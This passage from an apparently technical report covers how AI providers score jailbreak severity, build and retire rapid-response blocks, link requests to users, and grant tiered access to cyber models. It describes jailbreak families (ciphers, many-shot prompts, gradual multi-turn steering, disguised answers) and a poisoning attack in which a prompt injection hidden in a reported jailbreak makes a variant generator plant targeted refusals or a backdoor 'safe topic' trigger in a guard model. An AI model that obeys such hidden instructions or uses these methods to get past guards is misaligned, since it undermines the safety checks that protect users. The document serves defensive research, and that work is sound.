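In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It uses Anthropic's four criteria under slightly different names: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents strikingly similar. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the Forum's version.

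The Forum scores every criterion from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up a severity score, and the two "ease" criteria make up a likelihood score. Raters add the two scores to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a minimum and maximum rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools cannot rate highly.

The Forum defines the top scores more concretely. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards, whereas Anthropic's top score depends on how much the output helps experts. A 3 for scope requires the technique to work without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

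The scoring of discovery also changed, which would have mattered in June. Anthropic's draft gives full marks to a technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public" and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The Amazon technique was a simple rewording in a confidential report, so it could have received either score. The Forum gives a zero when finding the technique takes a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment. A simple secret trick would score well above zero on that test, which seems right because a stranger could find it the next day.

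The Forum also stresses that a company should handle a problem rated zero through its ordinary policies and security ratings, because a zero does not mean harmless. The framework is a trial version, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and take comments until 21 December 2026.

### Two invented exploits

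Suppose a provider has to rate two cyber jailbreaks. The "tutorial trick" has been on public forums for a year and gets the model to demonstrate one kind of website attack that beginners' courses teach. A research team spent three months and a lot of money on computing to find the "specialist technique". It gets the model to find unknown flaws and write malware, but a skilled operator has to steer the model through much of each job. Only the team and the provider know about it.

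Two raters agree about the tutorial trick and disagree about the specialist technique. Using the Forum's criteria, they give these scores:

| Criterion | Tutorial trick | Specialist technique, rater A | Specialist technique, rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple sum | 6 | 7 | 5 |

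The tutorial trick goes at the bottom of the Forum's scale and would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's, because free tools can already do what it does. Simply adding the scores, without giving capability gain a special role, would put the trick between the two ratings of the specialist technique.

The raters disagree most about capability gain. Rater A compares the specialist technique with public scanning tools and finds none that come close. Rater B compares it with another company's model, which has weak safeguards and can do part of the same work. On scope, rater A counts flaw-finding and malware as unrelated tasks. Rater B objects that the team had to rewrite its prompts to switch from one to the other, which looks like a redesign. On discovery, rater B thinks another team could assemble the technique from published parts for less money.

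Each of these positions is reasonable, so the register needs to record the final rating, the four scores, the reasons and the tools used for comparison. A reviewer can then see that most of the gap comes from the choice of comparison model.

Neither rater's discovery score accounts for a capable group that already has the technique and keeps it secret. If the provider finds earlier use in its logs, it should raise the rating regardless of the total score.

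Mozilla's 0DIN programme uses a formula that ranks the two exploits differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives it as:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of test subjects to which the jailbreak transfers, and F the average fidelity of the answers, roughly how close they come to a full harmful answer. The tutorial trick would score 5.9 if it worked on four of five vendors and eight of ten models, transferred to no other subject (R = 0) and had a fidelity of 0.9. The specialist technique would score 5.65 if it worked on one vendor and three models, transferred to two of three subjects and had the same fidelity. The formula measures how widely a jailbreak works, which is useful to an organisation that takes reports about many companies, but it is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains.

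### Lessons from software scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each software flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't change as attackers' tools improve. A jailbreak's score can fall even if the jailbreak stays the same, as the Log4Shell example shows.

CVSS gave software companies, security teams and regulators a common language, but it worked badly for deciding what to fix first. A flaw can score 9.8 even if nobody ever attacks it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a decision method that takes account of whether attackers are using a flaw and can automate the attack. Another system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, which lets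 an organisation reach the same coverage with about an eighth of the repair work.

A model provider can rely less on such estimates because it can search its stored conversations for the exploit's template and count the accounts that have used it. A CJS-2 exploit that fifty accounts used this week may deserve attention before a CJS-3 exploit that only the reporter has tried.

Resilient Cyber also points out that the four criteria leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak could make a customer service chatbot give a bad answer, or make an agent with access to a company's servers damage them. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique. One remedy is for each register entry to rate the exploit separately for each product.

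### Comparison with weaker models

Both scales depend on comparing a jailbroken model with whatever else an attacker could use, and it is hard to make that comparison fairly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. More than a year later, the Forum built a rating that depends on such a baseline.

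A fair test would use tasks that separate strong models from weak ones. Let B be the number of tasks that the best widely available tool completes, U the number that the provider's model completes without safeguards, and J the number that it completes when jailbroken. The share of the extra ability that the jailbreak unlocks is:

g = (J − B) / (U − B)

Suppose that the best available tool completes 4 of 20 tasks and the unprotected model completes 16. If a jailbroken model completes 13, the jailbreak has unlocked 9/12, or 75%, of the difference (g = 0.75). If it completes 5, the jailbreak has unlocked about 8%. The ends of the Forum's scale correspond roughly to g = 0 and g = 1.

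By this measure, the exploit demonstration in the Fable 5 case was a poor test because every model could write it. B therefore equals U, and the formula gives 0/0.

Speed and cost also count. A weaker model that needs fifty attempts and an expert to check them has not matched a model that succeeds on the first try. Anthropic's scale accounts for this by counting a jailbreak as a capability gain if it saves an attacker substantial time, money or expertise.

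Raters must also decide whether to assume that the comparison models' safeguards are on. FAR.AI spent about $24 to find a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5. If raters treat a model that cheap to break as freely available, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity rating of jailbreaks at every other company. This is reasonable for a single exploit, since the attacker could use the other model instead. But if every provider reasons this way, each can justify leaving its own jailbreaks unfixed by citing the others' weak safeguards.

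### Subjects outside the scales and the choice of rater

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so neither can be used to rate the crossword trick against the publisher's chatbot or a jailbreak that gets answers about biological weapons. Anthropic also treats fraud, scams and wallet theft as outside its cyber classifiers, so an exploit that let thousands of criminals generate convincing scam messages would have no obvious CJS level.

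The four criteria could carry over to biology, with some changes. Making a biological weapon takes many steps, so breadth should probably count for more. Capability gain would be harder to measure, because testers can run code to see whether it works but cannot safely build a weapon to check the instructions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that even narrow jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk subjects, and cite the Fable 5 shutdown. This is weak evidence because the shutdown shows how the government reacted, not what an attacker gained. Their general point is still sound, and Anthropic accepts it for cyberattacks in its rule about single dangerous outputs.

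The developer has most of the information needed for a rating, since only the developer and any testers it gives access to can run the model without safeguards to find U. It also has reasons to prefer a low rating, because a high one can lead to bad publicity, a stricter classifier that annoys customers, or government action. Finders have the opposite bias when rewards rise with severity. Governments can also overrate exploits, as Anthropic and Moussouris believe happened in June.

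Resilient Cyber says a scale owned by the companies it rates will face the same doubts as software makers that score the flaws in their own products. It would prefer that an existing security body own the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that is developing a score for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of the OWASP project, as are representatives of Anthropic and Google, so the project would not be wholly independent of developers.

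A more drastic proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have US agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies. The levels would apply to whole models, so companies would still need a way to rate individual exploits, but the examiners could check those ratings against the raw tests.

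Until someone outside can do that, a provider can at least have a second person score each exploit without seeing the first score, and record the date and the comparison models. Anthropic's rule that raters may raise a level but never lower it limits the company's discretion after scoring. The rule doesn't prevent a generous choice of comparison model, which can reduce capability gain to zero and end the scoring there.

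## Blocking a recorded exploit and its variants

The severity rating gives engineers a deadline, and they then have to decide what to build. A narrow block misses reworded prompts, and a broad one refuses innocent customers. Getting from a register entry to a block that avoids both problems takes seven steps:

1. Choose a blocking method that suits the exploit and the deadline.
2. Generate variants of the exploit, along with harmless requests that resemble it.
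3. Write or train the block.
4. Test it on attacks it has not seen and on ordinary harmless traffic.
5. Release it, at first silently, so that it records what it would have blocked without blocking anything.
6. Watch for wrongful refusals and for attacks that still get through.
7. Retire the block when it no longer does enough good to justify its refusals.

For the most severe exploits, a provider may have to skip the silent stage.

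Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists what the company weighs when choosing a response: whether the jailbreak is public, how good and universal it is, what each fix would cost, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. Adjusting an existing classifier often takes 1 to 10 days. Fixing a fundamental weakness can take weeks to months, because engineers may have to design a new defence.

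Some jailbreaks make the model much worse at its work, and engineers can leave those that ruin most answers until later. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two jailbreaks that disguise requests and answers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

### Six blocking methods

Suppose the publisher of detective novels wants to stop the hangman trick. The quickest way to block it is with a text pattern, such as a rule that rejects any message containing both "hangman" and "murderer". The rule takes almost no computing power to run, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. Peng and colleagues had a language model write a pattern for each attack, with up to five tries. Their software rejected any pattern that missed the attack or matched a known harmless prompt.

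Similarity search compares the embedding of each new request with the embeddings of recorded exploits and flags close matches. It can catch rewordings that a pattern misses, but it may also flag a harmless question about the rules of hangman. Peng and colleagues used it within two other methods to pick which stored material to apply to a request, but did not test it as a block by itself.

A classifier on text representations also starts from embeddings, but it uses a simple formula that engineers fit to separate attacks from harmless requests. Anthropic's first-stage check is such a formula, applied to the numbers the protected model computes internally. On recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that it did about as well as a small, specially trained classifier, with negligible added computation. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than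 either alone.

A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model. Engineers can put recorded attacks into its prompt as examples, and Peng and colleagues chose the five most similar to each incoming request. This needs no training, so the guard can use a new exploit as an example as soon as staff add it to the list. However, the guard has to process the extra text with every request.

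A protective addition is text that the system attaches to the user's prompt before the main model reads it. The publisher's addition might remind the bot to check whether its reply would reveal an ending in any form. Peng and colleagues had a language model write each addition and revise it until it stopped a recorded attack without making the target model refuse a harmless request. Honest users whose requests resemble the attack also get the addition, which may change the answers they receive.

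Fine-tuning trains the guard model further on recorded attacks, their variants and harmless requests. Peng and colleagues used 10,000 to 12,000 examples, half of them harmless, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters in a single pass through the data.

| Method | Main cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Almost nothing to run, but new wordings need new patterns | An exact prompt that many people are copying |
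| Similarity search | An embedding for each request and a list of exploits to maintain | Finding near copies for staff to review |
| Classifier on text representations | A short training run, then very little per request | Screening all traffic before a slower check |
| Examples in the guard's prompt | More text for the guard to read with every request | Covering a new exploit while engineers prepare training data |
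| Protective addition | Longer prompts and changed answers for some honest users | The first hours, when staff have one example and no variants |
| Fine-tuned guard | Thousands of examples, hours of training and retests of old exploits | Any exploit that needs a lasting block |

The publisher could combine these methods: add a text pattern on the day of the report, add examples to the guard's prompt the next day, and remove both once a fine-tuned guard is live.

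### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng and colleagues compared five of these methods in the November 2024 paper that introduced rapid response. They used six families of attack. One refines a request automatically until it works, another hides it inside a writing or coding task, and a third encodes it in a cipher. The other three involve asking the model to add a warning instead of refusing, filling a long prompt with examples of a model complying, and steering a conversation gradually over several messages. The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind the guard model Llama Guard 2.

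The defenders saw between one and 25 successful attacks from each family. Another language model then generated 1,000 variants per family, a step called proliferation. For each variant, the model summarised the strategy of a recorded attack and wrote a new prompt that used the same strategy with a different payload. The researchers tried new attacks with payloads that were not in the training data. They also tried an altered version of each family, for instance with misspelled words or another cipher, to imitate attackers who modify an exploit after a provider blocks it.

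Fine-tuning the guard worked best. After one example per family, it cut the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%, on average across the three models. An exploit that had worked half the time would now work about once in 500 attempts, and its altered version about once in 31. An attacker who can easily retry would therefore still get through with the altered version, though the provider could notice the many failed attempts.

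Text patterns also did well on the same attacks, cutting their success more than fifteenfold after one example. They lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the fine-tuned guard did, probably because a pattern matches particular characters and the alterations changed those characters. A pattern written for one cipher won't match a message that uses another, even though the trick is the same. The formula on embeddings also weakened considerably on altered attacks, while protective additions sometimes worked better on them than on the originals.

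Proliferation accounted for much of the fine-tuned guard's success. Counting original and altered attacks together, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average without variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per family. In the runs with fewer variants, Peng and colleagues repeated the existing examples to keep the training set the same size, so the gain came from more varied examples, not longer training. Variants roughly halved the attack success rate against text patterns and the embedding formula. They barely helped the protective additions, which had beaten fine-tuning when there were no variants.

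Using a more capable model to generate variants helped less than generating more of them. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest cut attack success against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, but the improvement was uneven across the models in between.

The experiment probably makes the defence look better than it is, for two reasons. The researchers designed the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker can keep changing an exploit until it gets past the new block. They also measured wrongful refusals on WildChat, the public collection that supplied the harmless training examples. Fine-tuning raised refusals only slightly, but the researchers acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to WildChat. A provider should therefore test a new block on harmless requests from a source not used in its training.

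### Variants and harmless look-alikes

Generating a thousand variants takes little effort, but some of them are wrong. In one of several failures that Peng and colleagues print, the generator was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions but instead wrote a request for instructions to make a device that warns a community of an emergency. Engineers who train the guard on such a prompt as an attack teach it to refuse people planning for emergencies.

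*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that checks for this. It runs at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a guard model to businesses. For each new threat, the system generates about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. A second program checks every label against a description of the threat and returns bad examples for repair.

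The harmless half is designed to resemble the harmful half. When the threat is a new style of disguise, the system puts ordinary requests into the same style so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the style as dangerous. Between 20% and 30% of these requests look risky but are harmless. When the threat is a new harmful subject, such as help with illegal gambling, all the harmless examples concern the same subject, for instance advice on quitting. For hangman, the publisher could similarly include games about animals and capital cities, plus a few about characters whose fate isn't secret.

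The harmless look-alikes matter because an outdated guard can block too much as well as too little. When role-play jailbreaks appeared, Sangfor's old guard flagged 97% of them, but it also flagged 67% of harmless role-play. It caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. After an update on each subject, it caught 98% of the role-play attacks and 99% of the harmful gambling requests, and wrongly flagged under 2% of harmless requests in both tests.

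Of the 4,000 examples, the system trains on every one that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones. Ming and colleagues present this selection as an important part of the design, but training on the full set gave almost the same accuracy. The main benefit is a smaller training set, which matters more over time because each update retrains on the data from all earlier threats.

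### Evidence from newer systems

Guards that aren't updated after training do badly against unfamiliar attacks. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard, 100 harmful requests in plain language, and it caught 72%. When they rewrote the same requests in three known jailbreak formats, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%. They built a small guard that recognises unfamiliar prompts and updates itself on them. It needed no more than two rounds of updates to adapt to half of the attack types, and afterwards its F1 score on the original data was 0.85.

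AdaptiveGuard's speed came with some loss of coverage. When Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation about territorial disputes, a subject that was new to it, it scored 0.19. Those requests look like ordinary questions, so the detector didn't flag them as unusual and never started an update.

Sangfor's system is the best evidence so far that rapid response works outside a laboratory. Between April and June 2026 the company met 15 threats that needed an update, and the system handled 14. Each of those took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. The other threat was an attack in a language in which the generating models write poor examples, and staff took it over after the system failed twice.

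To check that the guard had not just memorised Sangfor's traffic, the researchers tested it on three attacks reproduced from academic papers, and it scored 0.92 to 0.97. Its scores on six public safety benchmarks stayed about level through six updates. Sangfor was testing its own product, though it has released the test sets for the new threats.

The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so its success rate is not evidence about attacks spread over several messages. Each update also starts from a description and at least 30 examples, so the results don't test the claim that one example can be enough.

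Its release rule is worth copying, with one change. A new version goes live if it scores at least 0.95 on the new threat and loses no more than 0.05 on any earlier one. If it scores below 0.90 on the new threat, the system generates new data, and if it scores between 0.90 and 0.95, the system trains the guard for another round. Because each version is compared only with the previous one, a guard could lose 0.04 on an old exploit at every update without failing the check, and be 0.20 worse after five updates. On the reproduced attacks from the first threat, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.95 and then to 0.93 over two updates before recovering slightly. Comparing each version with the best earlier score on each threat would catch this drift.

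Most evidence about the largest models comes from their makers. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 took almost three weeks, compared with 24 hours for Sangfor, though Anthropic also had to satisfy the US government.

### When a late block is good enough

A provider that relies on rapid response accepts that at least one attacker will succeed before it can block the exploit. Peng and colleagues set out four conditions that make this acceptable: the provider spots new jailbreaks quickly, updates its defences quickly, uses a method that generalises to altered attacks, and faces attackers who can do little harm with each success.

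The second and third conditions look achievable. Sangfor's times show that an update can take a day when the pipeline is ready, and fine-tuning handles many altered attacks. The first condition depends on the detection and reporting channels that feed the register, and it largely determines the length of the delay. If an exploit circulates for 30 days before anyone notices, cutting the repair from ten days to one shortens the total exposure only from 40 days to 31.

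The last condition is the hardest to meet because it depends on the kind of harm, not on anything the provider builds. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic expects an attacker without expert training to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a block on the tenth day would cut off most of the help. But Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model.

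Anthropic's public contest gives some idea of how fast an attacker could work. Even after participants had answers to seven of the eight questions, the last one took each of them at least three hours. At three hours per question, 50 questions would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, which is longer than a 10-day repair. This estimate is rough, because the contest used an earlier classifier and a better jailbreak might answer each question in minutes. A real attacker might also be slower than the contestants, who received scores for their answers, because nobody would tell the attacker whether an answer was correct.

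Cyberattacks may not meet the condition, because one answer may be enough to carry them out. Anthropic says its protection is also weaker against weapons threats that need only a little guidance. In these areas, blocking an exploit after it has worked protects only against later attackers.

Blocking an exploit after two days prevents most of the harm from fraud, because one scam message written by a jailbroken model does little damage and a criminal needs thousands of them.

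Peng and colleagues also ask whether people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before they use it for anything dangerous. If so, the early uses give the provider a warning. This pattern seems plausible for jailbreaks that spread through public forums. A skilled group that develops its own technique has good reason not to test it first on the provider's live service.

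### Planted training data

A system that learns from attacks lets attackers influence what it learns. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who know how the response works might exploit it, and Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, showed how they could. They built a rapid response pipeline with the newer guard model Llama Guard 4 and used Google's Gemini models to generate the variants.

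The attacker submits a working jailbreak, which passes the provider's checks, but the text also contains a prompt injection: hidden instructions for the model that generates variants. The generator follows these instructions and writes examples of the attacker's choosing, and the pipeline labels them all as attacks. The attacker does not alter the labels or the harmless half of the data. Because the generator turns each report into several training examples, 18 planted reports were enough to poison 1% of a 6,000-example training set.

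The attack can serve two purposes. The first is to make the guard refuse harmless requests of a chosen type. After 1% poisoning, a guard refused 98% of harmless questions on professional law, compared with an average of 4.7% on subjects the attacker had not targeted. Other runs targeted multiple-choice questions, which the guard then refused every time, or harmless requests that mentioned a particular AI product. An attacker could use this to make a provider's service useless to one profession or to stop it from discussing a competitor.

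In the second, the attacker teaches the guard to treat an unrelated topic as a sign of safety, so anyone who knows the topic can add it to a harmful request. In the strongest result, the guard missed 96% of plainly worded harmful requests that contained the topic. It missed a smaller share when the request was already inside a jailbreak, and that share varied widely between jailbreak types.

These results come from a reconstruction. The researchers did not attack any company's live system, and they told the companies that might be affected before publishing. Huang and colleagues first presented *Rapid Poison* at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, with an abstract claiming that 1% poisoning flips "nearly all target labels". The full paper, in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, more cautiously describes the damage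 as substantial and "in some cases near-complete". The later wording fits the results better, since the same method made the guard refuse only 47% of questions on school biology.

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a language model screened each report before the generator saw it. It missed 10% of the planted reports and wrongly rejected 4% of the genuine ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 planted reports instead of 18 to do the same damage, and staff would be more likely to notice that many. The second defence, cleaning a suspicious report and then using it, worked badly. The cleaning often deleted the whole text or left parts of the hidden instructions behind, so it is safer to discard the report or pass it to a person.

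The other defence replaced the generator with a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. Refusals of harmless law questions fell from 98% to zero. The researchers caution that they used fixed, handwritten attacks, and that other teams have broken similar defences by adapting their attacks to them.

Several further checks follow from how the attack works:

- **Label checks.** A separate model can judge whether each generated example is really an attack, as Sangfor's system does. A plain question about contract law labelled as a jailbreak should fail.
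- **Limits per source.** No single reporter or group of linked accounts should supply more than a small share of the training examples.
- **Tests by subject and format.** Suppose the attacker targets a subject that makes up one request in 10,000. If the guard refuses nearly all of them, the overall false positive rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, and a general test of 10,000 harmless requests contains about one example. Staff would need a separate test for each subject, format and product name that matters to their customers.
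- **Records of origin.** If the register records which report produced each training example, staff can remove everything from a bad source and retrain.

These tests can't easily find a hidden safe topic, because only the attacker knows which topic to try. Stopping planted reports before training therefore matters most for that attack. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each threat before an update starts, and Ming and colleagues say they keep this step to make the system hard to poison.

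Huang and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that a rapid response system cannot combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to manipulated data. The resistant generator stopped the one attack they tried on it, and Sangfor's confirmation step takes about two hours of a day-long process. The experiments do establish that a provider should treat every reported jailbreak, including those that work, as untrusted input.

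### How false positives build up

Each block refuses a few harmless requests, and a provider that only adds blocks eventually refuses many. If k blocks each wrongly flag a share f of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one block flags is

1 − (1 − f)^k

The totals below are for f = 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,000, and a service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day.

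| Number of blocks | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| 50 | 0.50% | about 49,900 |
| 200 | 1.98% | about 198,000 |

If their mistakes didn't overlap, five such blocks would together match the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's entire system. Similar blocks often make mistakes on the same requests, so the real total would be lower.

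Text patterns are the most likely to block harmless requests, because a request is refused if any one pattern matches. Small tests are too weak to reveal the problem. A pattern that matches none of 6,000 harmless test prompts could still match as many as one in 2,000 harmless requests. To be reasonably sure that a block's false positive rate is below one in 10,000, engineers need to test it on about 30,000 harmless requests and get no matches.

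A single fine-tuned guard avoids adding up the mistakes of separate guards. After each update, engineers can adjust its threshold, the score above which it blocks a request, to hold the refusal rate constant, as Peng and colleagues did. But if the guard has become worse at telling attacks from harmless requests, it will then miss more attacks. Retraining a detector weekly on its own labels, for example, can cause this.

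Some providers accept the refusals on purpose, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its earlier models had.

If the publisher decides that all its blocks together may refuse no more than one harmless message in 1,000, an engineer who wants to add a block once that limit is reached has to narrow an existing one, merge two, or retire one. The engineers should count refusals among particular groups as well as the total. Blocks on word puzzles, for example, would mostly affect readers who enjoy word puzzles, and a low average would hide how often those readers are refused.

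### Retiring a block

Temporary blocks should have an expiry date from the start. A text pattern used until the next guard update is unnecessary once the new guard catches the same attacks, and if nobody is responsible for removing it, it may keep blocking people's requests for years.

For other blocks, staff need to find out what would happen without them. They can first run the exploit and its variants against the current model with the block switched off. When the publisher did this for the crossword trick on model 3.0, the trick worked in 2 of 40 trials, so the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. That is too high to retire the block and rely on the model's own resistance.

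If another block covers the exploit, staff can return the old one to silent mode for a few weeks and review the requests that only it would have stopped. Suppose an old pattern flags 400 messages in a month and the guard blocks 390 of them anyway. If the other ten are harmless, the pattern only adds needless refusals. If even one is a real attack, engineers can add it to the guard's training data before they retire the pattern.

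Sometimes a provider has to replace a whole generation of blocks. Anthropic's earlier system checked questions and answers separately, and Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited this. One scattered pieces of a harmful request across a longer text, and the other had the model disguise its answer. The answer checker could not detect the disguise without the question, and more training examples would not have fixed that, so the researchers built the current classifier, which checks the question and answer together.

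Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. At the old rate, they would have expected about four in the second test, and would have found two or fewer by chance roughly one time in five. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run at first, until the two-stage design and the checks on the model's internal activations made it cheaper.

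When staff retire a block, they should keep a working copy along with the exploit template. If the exploit succeeds against a later model, they can restore the old block within minutes while engineers train a new one.

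## Linking requests to the people who send them

Unlike a block, a ban has to stop a person, but the provider sees only requests, each sent from a network address with an account's credentials. To recognise a banned person, the provider needs something that the person will still have next week and that few other people share.

### What a ban can attach to

| Attached to | Cost to honest users | How easily an attacker replaces it | Whom it can hit by mistake |
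|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | None | Very easily | Everyone at the same university or on the same mobile network |
| Device | Some privacy | Easily | Families and library users who share a computer |
| Account | A sign-up form | Very easily, since email addresses are free | The owner of a stolen account |
| Payment method | Needing a card | Easily, with virtual or stolen cards | The cardholder, or colleagues on a company card |
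| Organisation | Registration details, which most individuals lack | With some effort, through a new company | Every innocent employee |
| Verified identity | Showing a passport or similar document, often with a selfie | With difficulty | One person, who has no other identity to use |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on eight months of investigations, gives evidence that attackers replace the cheaper identifiers. One operator used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary household connections. Banning a proxy's IP address could cut off the household. Other attackers used stolen credentials, including one access key used for about three weeks to attack further organisations. An organisation can also be a front. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese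 AI developer, resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to it.

A verified identity is the hardest identifier to replace, because most people have only one or two identity documents and an attacker needs somebody else's document or cooperation to get another. For the same reason, mistaken bans do the most damage here, since someone wrongly banned by passport cannot sign up again as they could after a ban by email address.

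OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that businesses building on its models make their users log in. It adds that linking the log-in to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account may help, and that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces risk further.

Weak ties between accounts are more useful in combination. Suppose that a million people open accounts and 1,000 of them are banned users coming back. Half of the returning users share a network address with their old account, and 1% of the honest newcomers share one with a banned account by coincidence. The address match picks out 500 returning users and 9,990 honest people, so about 5% of the people it flags are returning users. Suppose also that 100 of those 500 reuse their old payment card, while only one of the 9,990 honest people shares a card with a banned account. Of the 101 people who match on both address and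 card, 99% are returning users.

That second figure is right only if honest people's matches are independent, and within a household they are not. The mother of a banned teenager has the same address and perhaps the same card. If just 1% of the 9,990 honest matches were such relatives, the combined test would flag about 100 returning users and 100 innocent people. A provider that bans on combined signals therefore has to consider why two accounts might share them.

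### Customers with many users of their own

Much of a provider's traffic comes from businesses that put the model inside their own products. If the publisher of detective novels rented its chatbot's model from a provider, questions from 50,000 readers would all arrive through the publisher's account. If one reader asked for help writing malware, the provider could tell that the request came from the publisher, but not which reader sent it. It would have to cut off all 50,000 readers or ask the publisher to investigate.

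OpenAI's customers can link requests to individual users by sending a safety identifier, a stable code, with each request. When a user logs in, the customer's software hashes their email address or internal user number and attaches the result to everything they send. For visitors who haven't logged in, the customer can send a session code instead. OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* explains that the field replaced an older one called "user". OpenAI recommends the code but does not require it. Without it, however, OpenAI may suspend the customer's whole organisation over one person's behaviour.

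The code doesn't contain the reader's name, but it lets OpenAI link all of one reader's questions, which may themselves reveal who is asking. If the publisher and a bank hash email addresses in the same way, a person who uses both services has the same code at each, and OpenAI could connect the two histories. Hashing internal user numbers, which OpenAI also allows, avoids this because each business numbers its users differently. But someone blocked at the bank then has a different code at the publisher and isn't recognized there.

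How well this works depends on the customer. If a publisher creates a new code for every visit, a block lasts only until the reader's next visit, and if it sends the same code for everybody, blocking one reader blocks them all. A dishonest customer, such as someone secretly reselling access, could give one attacker a hundred codes, which would look to OpenAI like a hundred people who each did a little. OpenAI could notice that the customer's users hardly ever return, but it can't check the codes directly. It also can't stop a blocked reader from opening a new account with the publisher, so it tells customers to prevent this themselves.

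Software between the customer and the provider can also break the link unnoticed. *AI Gateway*, a user's bug report about a service run by the hosting company Vercel, describes how the gateway passed a code written for Anthropic's system to OpenAI, which rejected it for being longer than 64 characters. The gateway then sent the request again under its own credentials, moving it from the customer's account to the gateway's. It reported success, so the customer saw no error.

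Anthropic has a similar optional field and tells developers not to put names, email addresses or phone numbers in it. Its *API Safeguards Tools* also suggests that businesses require people to sign up before using Claude through their product, and that they warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as examples of providers that use such codes. Google isn't among the examples, though that is weak evidence about what Google asks of its customers.

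### Approving users instead of banning them

Banning leaves access open and removes the people who abuse it. With access control, the provider gives its most dangerous capabilities only to people it has checked. This makes easily created accounts much less useful to an attacker, because a banned user who opens a new one gets only the capabilities open to everyone.

In August, OpenAI divided Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security work, into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and it removes the outer safeguards from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research, including work on whether a flaw can be exploited. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many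 defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

OpenAI tested the tiers on requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing log-in checks. Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards. Under Daybreak Blue it completed only 2.0%, because the model itself still refused nearly all the rest. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95%. The test covers only advanced work, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with routine defence.

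Access to the strongest models has since narrowed. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By November, according to OpenAI, only businesses could apply for Red, although some individuals had it as an exception. The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red.

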